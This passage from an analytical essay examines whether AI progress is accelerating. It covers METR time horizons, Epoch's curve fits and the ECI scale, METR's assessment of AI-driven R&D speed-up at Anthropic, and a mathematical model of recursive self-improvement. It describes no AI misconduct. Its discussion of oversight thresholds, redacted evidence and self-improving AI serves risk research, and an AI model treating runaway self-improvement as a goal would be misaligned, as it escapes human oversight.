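The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is also uncertain. The reanalysis that tried four ability curves estimated the frontier 80% horizon on METR's own tasks at only about 6 minutes, because some tasks are far harder than the average task of the same length. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model of his gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that what looked like differences in difficulty in the reanalysis were really errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans.

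Naam's more important claim is that the gap between benchmark and workplace time horizons is growing, because a constant ratio between the two would not affect the doubling time. He found that OpenAI's real-world 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend would predict.

The success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allow a rough check at other levels of reliability. From March to October, the share of tasks OpenAI's agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's logistic curve passes through those percentages, with each group placed at the geometric middle of its range, the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. It doubled about every five months, which is faster than METR's long-run trend but slower than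 METR's 89-day doubling time.

The 80% horizon on the same curves rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. This calculation uses only four rounded percentages and extends the curves well below two hours. The mix of tasks that researchers gave their agents may also have changed over those months. But the calculation shows how Naam could find slow progress in a period when OpenAI's success rates on multi-hour tasks at least doubled.

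## Epoch's comparison of eight growth curves, and why the scale matters

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight candidate curves to four measures of AI capability. One of the curves is two straight lines with a break between them, a shape that the reanalysis of METR's data that ended in a four-way tie did not include. The four measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code.

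### Eight curves and a forecasting test

In the table, t is time and y is the measure. The last column shows what each curve means when y is the logarithm of the time horizon.

| Curve | Formula for y | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | exponential |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | two exponentials, with a possible jump between them |
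| Piecewise line | one line, or two with a break | exponential, with at most one trend break |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | superexponential, growth rate rising more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | superexponential, growth rate rising steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | superexponential, with the rise slowing if p is below 2 and quickening if p is above 2 |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | double exponential |
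| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch used expanding-window cross-validation to judge the curves by their forecasts, since a flexible curve can fit the past closely and go wrong immediately afterwards. For ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, recorded the curve's forecast errors on later models, then added one more model and repeated this until the data ran out. The first cutoff was January 2024 for METR's horizons, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their root mean square error over the six months after each cutoff.

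Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. To check for this, Epoch prepared the data in four ways. One used only models that set a record, one used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two used daily series of the best score so far. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

### Three measures accelerated and one did not

ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index all sped up relative to a single straight line. The reasoning split, which gives reasoning models a separate trend from other models, produced the best forecasts across the three. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in text before answering, started at a higher level than other models and improved about two to three times as fast.

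This is decent evidence for a trend break. It is weaker evidence against a growth rate that keeps rising, because on each measure several upward-bending curves did nearly as well as the winner. Epoch tested how stable its rankings were by removing one observation, or a tenth of the daily data, at a time. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch describes the method as approximate and says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

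Epoch also had the benefit of hindsight when it gave reasoning models their own line, because it already knew they had turned out differently. A forecaster in June 2024 couldn't have separated them, because the first ones, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out that September. Reasoning is also not the only possible cause of the difference, since developers began using more computing power to produce answers, and more reinforcement learning in training, within the same few months.

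Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate, and a single straight line predicted the results best. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks like these, which allow few attempts and no outside tools. However, the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts WeirdML results into task lengths and finds that one curve fits well from June 2023 to February 2026. Since it uses the same benchmark, it adds little independent support.

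The three measures that accelerated draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning has worked best. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose quality is harder to verify.

### How fast ECI has risen

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* had measured the change in ECI earlier. It fitted two straight lines, which had to meet, to the scores of the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025. The lines met on 8 April 2024. ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1.

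The broken line had a better BIC than a single line in about 80% of random resamples of the data. Epoch did not compare the broken line with a smooth exponential in this analysis.

The 90% interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before the first reasoning models came out. This may be because the two lines have to meet. If ECI jumped in September 2024 and then climbed faster, connected lines could fit that only by starting the faster climb too early.

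The latest public trend, which Epoch AI fitted to data from 1 September 2026, uses separate lines for record-setting models with and without reasoning, and allows a gap between them. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year, and those with reasoning gained 14. The reasoning line starts in September 2024, 4.7 points above the other. If the lines were extended backwards, they would cross in February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed.

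By June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the older trend would have been. The initial jump accounts for about a quarter of that difference, and the steeper slope for the rest.

The slope shows little sign of having kept rising. A line through the record-setting reasoning models up to GPT-5, released in August 2025, gains about 14 points a year, and a line through the records from GPT-5 onwards gains about 17. But joining just the first and last models of each period gives about 15 points a year for both. With only 13 models, a small rise in slope would be hard to distinguish from scatter. Epoch's trend, extended to the end of 2026, reaches 170, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176, which is as wide as nearly nine months of progress.

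### A higher level or a steeper slope

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model appeared two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's own version of the index, it represented about six months of progress in two. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers four explanations:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind on ECI.
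- Anthropic used an unusually large amount of training compute, which brought later gains forward. Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model.
- The model was learning general skills, such as planning and correcting errors, that would help with longer and longer tasks.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to triple the pace of progress.

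Catching up or using more compute would raise the level of capability without speeding up later progress. General skills or more productive researchers could raise the slope, which would make later progress faster. The table compares these possibilities for an index that normally gains 14 points a year, with points counted from the previous model. In every case except the old trend, the new model arrives after two months with six months' worth of progress.

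| Months | Old trend | Later gains brought forward | Lasting one-off gain | Slope tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 7 | 9.3 | 14 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 | 11.7 | 21 |
| 12 | 14 | 14 | 18.7 | 42 |

The new model's score is the same in the last three columns, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. If the developer has only brought gains forward, the index stays flat until the old trend catches up. After a lasting one-off gain, the index stays 4.7 points ahead of the old trend. Only the last column shows a lasting change of pace, and by month four its index is already well above the others.

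Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke, a catch-up or extra compute. He cited an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Since AI research also needs computing power, Todd estimated that this gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, well short of threefold. A reader of his post doubted the explanation based on general skills, pointing out that a junior programmer who does well on projects lasting several weeks still can't lead one that lasts years.

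Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend on ECI. The three models that set public records between March and June 2026 were all within two points of Epoch's line, although Mythos is not among them. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single step at Mythos, but that Anthropic's unreleased models are not.

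### The same progress in different units

Epoch says progress has accelerated when the slope of its measure rises. For ECI, that means a positive second derivative. For the logarithm of METR's time horizon, it means the horizon itself is growing superexponentially. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a five-point gain in ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon when Epoch launched the index, so the two can describe the same history.

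Suppose that relationship were exact. An AI system whose horizon doubled every four months would then have this record:

| Month | Horizon in hours | Doublings since the start | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 130 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 135 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 140 |
| 12 | 8 | 3 | 145 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 150 |

Progress measured in hours has positive acceleration and positive jerk, but both are zero when it is measured in doublings or index points, because the gains are constant. If the index grew exponentially, with yearly gains of 5, 10 and 20 points, the horizon would grow 2-fold, then 4-fold, then 16-fold. Task length would then be growing double exponentially, because its logarithm would be growing exponentially.

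With the same conversion, Epoch's slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year correspond to doubling times of about 7.2 and 3.9 months. These are close to METR's long-run doubling time of seven months and its possible doubling time of four months for 2024.

The test for superexponential growth, whether C'/C is rising, doesn't work on ECI because the index has no meaningful zero. Epoch chose the scale for convenience, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the table, the index's proportional gains fall from 3.8% to 3.4%. Subtracting 120 from every score would make them fall from 50% to 20%, without any change in the AI system.

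The effect of changing the unit can be written down exactly. If C is one measure of capability and S = f(C) is another, then

S'' = f'(C)·C'' + f''(C)·(C')²

When C rises in a straight line, C'' is zero and only the last term remains. Its sign depends only on which way f bends. The jerk of S is then f'''(C)·(C')³, which also depends only on the conversion between units. Moving the zero or changing the size of the unit leaves f straight, but any other conversion can create or remove acceleration or jerk.

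*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) shows how much this can matter. It fits an S-curve to METR's horizons to estimate the inflection point, where acceleration changes from positive to negative, and finds that recent progress lies on the nearly straight middle part of the curve. It doesn't claim that a plateau is certain. The fit minimises squared errors in the horizon itself, not in its logarithm, so the longest horizons dominate it, as they did the hyperbola fitted on LessWrong.

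A straight line through METR's time horizon estimates for GPT-5 (3 hours) and Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5.3 hours) gives about 7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the day after the paper. METR estimated about 12 hours, but the interval around that estimate starts at 5.3 hours, so this one model isn't enough to rule out linear growth.

### How Epoch builds the ECI scale

Epoch AI observes that AI benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score close to the maximum. To follow progress for longer, Epoch has to combine benchmarks of different difficulty, even though few models have been tested on all of them.

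Epoch does this with item response theory, the exam-analysis method that also produced the four-way tie. Here, AI models are the students and whole benchmarks are the exams. A student who does well on a hard exam probably has more ability than one who does equally well on an easy exam, and you can tell which exams are harder by comparing the results of students who took more than one.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score:

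p = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
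| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same ten-point gain adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Raw scores would make progress look more than twice as fast on ARC-AGI, but Epoch can use the fitted slopes to treat both as the same gain in capability.

ECI points are equal steps in one exact sense. Under the formula, gaining a given number of points always multiplies a model's odds on a benchmark, p/(1 − p), by the same factor. Ten points multiply the odds on WeirdML by about 2.2, which takes a model from 20% to 36%, or from 50% to 69%.

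Epoch goes further and says that a rise from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Benchmark scores can't establish this. Define a new scale, S = 2^(C/5), which doubles with every five points of ECI, and let T be a benchmark's difficulty on the new scale. The formula becomes

p = S^β/(S^β + T^β)

where β is 5α/ln 2. It predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. Steady progress is a straight line on the old scale and an exponential on the new one, and no set of scores could show which scale measures capability correctly.

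METR's curve has this second form, with the time horizon in place of S and the length of the task in place of T. METR and Epoch therefore use the same kind of formula, but METR reports its result in hours and Epoch reports something closer to a logarithm. This difference in scale explains much of the apparent disagreement between an exponential chart of horizons and a straight chart of ECI.

Calling ECI points equal steps of capability would first require evidence that the logistic shape holds for all the benchmarks. A lopsided S-curve might fit the scores about as well but stretch one end of the scale. The distance between two models would also have to be similar whichever benchmarks were used. Even then, the points would be equal steps only in test performance. To have a wider meaning, they would need a constant relationship with something outside the tests, such as the logarithm of the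 time people take to do a task. Epoch's rule of five points per doubling is a start, but it is approximate and describes the relationship when the index launched.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind ECI, reports that estimated capability rises roughly in a straight line. The method uses no information about dates or computing power, so it doesn't impose that line on the data. But the straight line doesn't show that the steps are equal, since S would rise exponentially over the same years.

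The change of pace in 2024 depends less on the choice of scale than the shape of the trend does. It appears as a steeper line in C and as a higher growth rate in S. A scale that shrank the points above about 127 to roughly half their size would hide the change, but the curves of benchmarks that cross that level would then have a kink there, which the logistic formula doesn't allow.

A change in the mix of tests could produce a false break without any such kink. If benchmark makers shifted towards mathematics and coding when developers did, the index would increasingly measure the skills that were improving fastest.

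### Jerk in percentage scores

Looking for jerk in the raw scores of a single benchmark is much worse. Suppose a model's ability rises by the same amount every year, and its score follows a logistic curve. These are the results, in percentage points:

| Year | Score | Gain | Change in gain | Third difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | | | |
| 1 | 4.7 | 2.9 | | |
| 2 | 11.9 | 7.2 | 4.2 | |
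| 3 | 26.9 | 15.0 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 23.1 | 8.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 73.1 | 23.1 | 0.0 | −8.1 |
| 6 | 88.1 | 15.0 | −8.1 | −8.1 |
| 7 | 95.3 | 7.2 | −7.8 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 98.2 | 2.9 | −4.2 | 3.6 |

The third difference is 3.6 in year 3, when the score is climbing quickly, and 3.6 again in year 8, when there is almost nothing left to gain. It is positive in year 8 because the yearly gains, though still shrinking, are shrinking by less each time.

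For a smooth logistic curve p(t) whose ability rises at a constant rate k, the jerk is

p''' = k³p(1 − p)(1 − 6p + 6p²)

The last bracket is zero when p is about 21% or 79%. Jerk is positive below 21%, negative between 21% and 79%, and positive again above 79%. Acceleration changes sign only once, at 50%, so progress on the test is slowing toward zero throughout the second stretch of positive jerk.

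On ARC-AGI, the stretch of negative jerk covers about 12.5 ECI points, which a series of models improving steadily at 14 points a year would cross in about eleven months. Their score would rise from 5% to 95% in two years, and its jerk would be positive, then negative, then positive again, even though the models improved at a constant rate on ECI. Converting each score to the logarithm of its odds removes this effect, because it turns the logistic curve back into a straight line.

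### Time, cost and money

Some measures, such as hours of skilled work, dollars of revenue and the price of renting a chip, have units that mean something outside the test. Each has a true zero, and a doubling has a definite meaning, so it makes sense to calculate a growth rate and to claim that the rate has risen. But each measures something narrower than capability, and other things also affect it.

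Task length fits this description, though Fithian's results showed that a task twice as long need not be twice as hard. The hours also have to correspond to work that someone wants done. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running its models. A change in the mix of tasks could therefore change the overall success rate even if the agents stayed the same.

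Todd prefers revenue, because customers are unlikely to keep paying for an AI system that does well only on tests. By his figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first part of 2026 it was growing 8-fold a year. Taken at face value, this is superexponential growth.

Yet neither company needs to have sped up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If a company growing 3.5-fold starts with 90% of revenue and one growing tenfold has the other 10%, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, then 5.1-fold, 6.6-fold and 8.2-fold. The total can never grow faster than tenfold a year. Anthropic did grow faster in early 2026, at an annualized rate of 81-fold over three months, but Todd doubted that this could continue because there wasn't enough computing power to serve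 so many customers.

The price of computing power had been falling by about 30% a year as chips improved, but by the time Todd wrote, it had risen by 30% in four months. The price should rise if AI workers are becoming more valuable faster than companies can add chips. A chip shortage would also raise it, even if AI systems had stopped improving.

OpenAI has more direct estimates of what AI is worth to its researchers. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. List prices don't necessarily reflect what the work is worth, so OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. It would take at least two such surveys to calculate a growth rate and at least three to see whether that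 rate was rising.

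## The pace of progress at Anthropic since October 2025

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from its use of AI in its own research. The assessment includes models that Anthropic had built but not released. Public benchmark records leave out such models, which are often a company's best.

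### Eleven weeks of access

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The records covered unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to those models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

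Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing information. METR's findings did depend on it, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress (better results from the same computing power) and details of possible bottlenecks. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

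Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend, but they have only METR's judgment for much of the other evidence. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it.

### A slope about twice as steep

The benchmark trend is based on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's simpler description of the speedup, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

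*dprkay's Shortform*, a set of LessWrong comments (dprkay, 2026), gives the recent trend on METR's graph as about 29 points a year, which puts the earlier trend at about 15. If Epoch's rule of five points per doubling of the time horizon also holds for Anthropic's index, the doubling time has fallen from about four months to about two.

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

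The problem of scale arises here too, because the newest models pass most of the tasks. The distance between them therefore depends on how much harder the few remaining tasks are, which is hard to tell from the scores. Shrinking every point above the October 2025 level to 58% of its length would turn a ratio of 1.9 into 1.1. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also found Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly saturated, which makes the upper end of the scale harder to calibrate.

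Including models from all developers lowers the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that some of the later rise was only catching up, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would be some reason to prefer 1.9 to 1.4.

METR also used the redacted evidence to reach its overall judgment. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though some disagreed. The majority would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

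### What the unreleased models add

The system card Anthropic released with Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the ratio at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

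These models help test another explanation, that Anthropic's Mythos model brought a single jump in spring 2026 and the pace was the same before and after it. Suppose the index gains 15 points a year, except for one jump of 9.5 points six months after October 2025. A line fitted from October onwards would have a slope 1.7 times the earlier one after both nine and twelve months, and about 1.45 times after two years. A jump alone can therefore produce a ratio of 1.7 for a while, but it doesn't explain a rise to 1.9 as new models arrive.

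The new scores slightly favour a lasting change of slope. After a year, the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 times the old pace is only three index points, and the error on one model's score can be that large. For example, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its public index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

There could also have been both a jump and a steeper slope. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph with other trend lines, and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the slope before. Starting the faster trend ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to affect Anthropic's research, raises the ratio to 1.69. dprkay still thinks a jump is hard to avoid, because the first Mythos model was so much better than Claude Opus 4.7. These are one reader's fits to a published graph, and dprkay warns that the errors are so large that the whole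 pattern could be noise.

### What could have raised the pace

METR did not expect to find much acceleration, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power. A faster pace should therefore require much faster growth in some input. METR is confident that growth in training compute, the most obvious candidate, did not speed up.

It guesses that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from AI. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

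Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. This seems right for a single breakthrough but doubtful for hiring, since a larger staff stays larger. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mention hiring as a cause, and one of those two calls it the biggest factor. Another researcher favors a "non-AI factor" that Anthropic redacted.

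AI still mostly assists people in their work. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more of their ideas. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although staff described early signs of such contributions.

Employees report much larger gains than METR does. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the results as very weak evidence.

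An answer of 12 could be accurate even if the pace of research had only doubled. Suppose half the time in a research project goes on work that AI speeds up, and the other half on waiting for training runs, which AI doesn't shorten. If AI makes the first half 12 times as fast, the whole project goes 1.85 times as fast, compared with 1.71 times for a sixfold gain. So productivity could double again, as the polls suggest, while the laboratory's pace rose by 8%.

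The same distinction matters for Anthropic's other productivity figures. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined a claim that Mythos had brought a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means that AI is as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood considered that very unlikely.

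In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

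A May survey by METR (2026) suggests that not everyone expects their gains from AI to keep accelerating. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027, a smaller increase than the year before. METR also gives tentative reasons to doubt the size of these figures.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic has set a threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development more closely. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

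The private report was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

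In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press article on KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

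METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, on similar grounds. It objected that a small staff survey provided little evidence, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

Anthropic's published estimates then rose through the autumn. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Zvi, and the Haiku card put it at 1.7. Both are below the threshold of 2. METR's figures are right at the threshold if it refers to the total pace, but fall a little short if it counts only the part that comes from AI, since going from 1.2 to 2 times the old pace is a factor of about 1.7.

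Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement in full.

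McCandlish's agreement carries some weight because he has seen the redacted evidence, but he and METR relied on much of the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation. The defence of the redactions is reasonable, but it doesn't obviously rule out further outside review. Anthropic could, for example, let a second group of outsiders check METR's reasoning in confidence.

### Whether the rate is still rising

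METR's result is fairly good evidence that the growth rate of capability at Anthropic has risen, at least on tasks that are easy to check. METR warns that gains on such tasks may overstate the improvement on other work, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any speedup measured against that period look larger.

The ratio of 1.9 compares two averages, so it doesn't show whether the rate is still rising. The pace could have jumped once in October 2025, or it could have climbed every month since.

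Some evidence hints that the pace is still rising. METR's list of ways it could be underestimating the acceleration begins with signs that some growth rates have recently increased further. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reproduces the list in German. METR's account of the causes also hints at a rise. If AI's contribution grew during the year, the total pace went up unless the other causes weakened over the same period. dprkay favours the view that the pace did go up, from about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 to 2 times only recently.

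The longer history is also suggestive, because the pace of Epoch AI's industry-wide index nearly doubled in 2024 and the pace of Anthropic's index has nearly doubled since. But the second rise comes from a different index and a single company, and Epoch's public trend had steepened little further since GPT-5. Epoch's comparison of curve shapes also slightly favoured separate straight lines over smooth bends.

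Results from further models could show which of three possible histories is right. All three gain 29 points between October 2025 and October 2026, and the table continues each of them. In the first, the pace jumped to 29 points a year and stays there. In the second, the pace started at 15 points a year and rises by 28 each year, reaching 43 by October 2026. In the third, the pace started at 15 and grows exponentially, doubling every seven months and reaching 50 by October 2026.

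| Months after October 2026 | Constant pace | Steadily rising pace | Rise speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 points | 12 points | 15 points |
| 6 | 15 points | 25 points | 34 points |
| 12 | 29 points | 57 points | 96 points |

The three paths are hard to tell apart with the data so far. Halfway through the past year, the paths were at 14.5, 11 and 10 points, and a typical model might easily score three points above or below its trend.

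Suppose Anthropic completes one model a month and each score has a typical error of three points. With twelve models, an analyst could estimate the yearly rise in the pace only to within about 24 points, almost as much as the 28-point rise in the second history. Six more models would cut that error to about 8.5 points, small enough to distinguish a steady 28-point yearly rise from a constant pace. Detecting a rise half that size would take about a year of additional models.

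It takes longer to show that the rise itself is speeding up. After six more months, the typical error in measuring the speed-up would still be slightly larger than the speed-up in the third history, even though that history is extreme. After twelve more months and twelve more models, the speed-up would be three to four times the error.

Testing more versions of the same models would not help much, because a longer record reduces the error far more than a denser one. Versions of one model also tend to share its strengths and weaknesses, so their errors are not independent. dprkay suspects that some results on METR's graph come from early and late versions of the same model, since they have the same date and differ by less than two points.

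These times also assume that Anthropic's index can still measure the new models. At 29 points a year, the gap between today's best model and one from October 2027 would be as large as the gap between the best models of October 2025 and today's. The benchmarks are already close to saturation, so Anthropic would have to add harder tests, which could create a false jump or drop in the index where the old and new tests join. Outsiders would also need the scores of unreleased models, which they have now only because Anthropic let METR publish them.

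## When AI that improves AI would make growth superexponential

METR guesses that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. If so, better AI is speeding up AI research, which produces better AI. People call this loop recursive self-improvement, though METR (2026) warned in July that they mean different things by it. Some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback above some minimum strength. A strong loop keeps pushing the growth rate up, but growth can still slow down if the loop is weak.

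### The feedback equation

The simplest model of such a loop is

dA/dt = cA^φ

where A is the level of the technology, c is a positive constant and φ is the feedback exponent. If φ is 0, the technology improves at the same pace however good it already is. If φ is 1, doubling the level doubles the pace, and if φ is 2, doubling the level quadruples it. A negative φ means that each advance makes the next one slower.

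To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^φ and integrate from a starting level of 1. Unless φ is exactly 1, this gives A^(1−φ) = 1 + (1 − φ)ct. The three cases are then:

- φ below 1: A = (1 + (1 − φ)ct)^(1/(1−φ)), which grows like a power of time
- φ equal to 1: A = e^(ct), an exponential
- φ above 1: A = 1/(1 − (φ − 1)ct)^(1/(φ−1)), a hyperbola that reaches infinity at t = 1/((φ − 1)c)

The growth rate is cA^(φ−1), so it rises with A only if φ is above 1. For a long time, the growth rate of world population was roughly proportional to its size, as it would be if φ were about 2.

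Differentiating the equation twice more gives the acceleration and the jerk:

A'' = c²φA^(2φ−1)

A''' = c³φ(2φ − 1)A^(3φ−2)

Since c and A are positive, the jerk has the same sign as φ(2φ − 1). The jerk is negative when φ is between 0 and 1/2 and positive when φ is greater than 1/2. Growth is superexponential only when φ is greater than 1.

| φ | Shape of the curve | Jerk | Growth rate | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
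|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | t^0.5 | positive | falling | 4 |
| 0 | t | zero | falling | 2 |
| 0.25 | t^1.33 | negative | falling | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | t² | zero | falling | 1.41 |
| 0.6 | t^2.5 | positive | falling | 1.32 |
| 1 | e^(ct) | positive | constant | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1/(T − t)² | positive | rising | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1/(T − t) | positive | rising | 0.5 |

(The first row has positive jerk because its progress is slowing down by less and less.)

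Take φ = 0.6, and choose c so that the first doubling takes a year. The yearly levels are

1, 2, 3.44, 5.37, 7.83, 10.87

The yearly gains are 1, 1.44, 1.93, 2.46 and 3.04. They increase by 0.44, 0.49, 0.54 and 0.58, and the third differences are about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.04, so velocity, acceleration and jerk are all positive. But the yearly growth factor falls from 2 to 1.72, 1.56, 1.46 and 1.39, and each doubling takes 32% longer than the one before. A technology with φ between 1/2 and 1 would pass Orban's test for a jolt while its growth rate fell.

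### Growing inputs and partial automation

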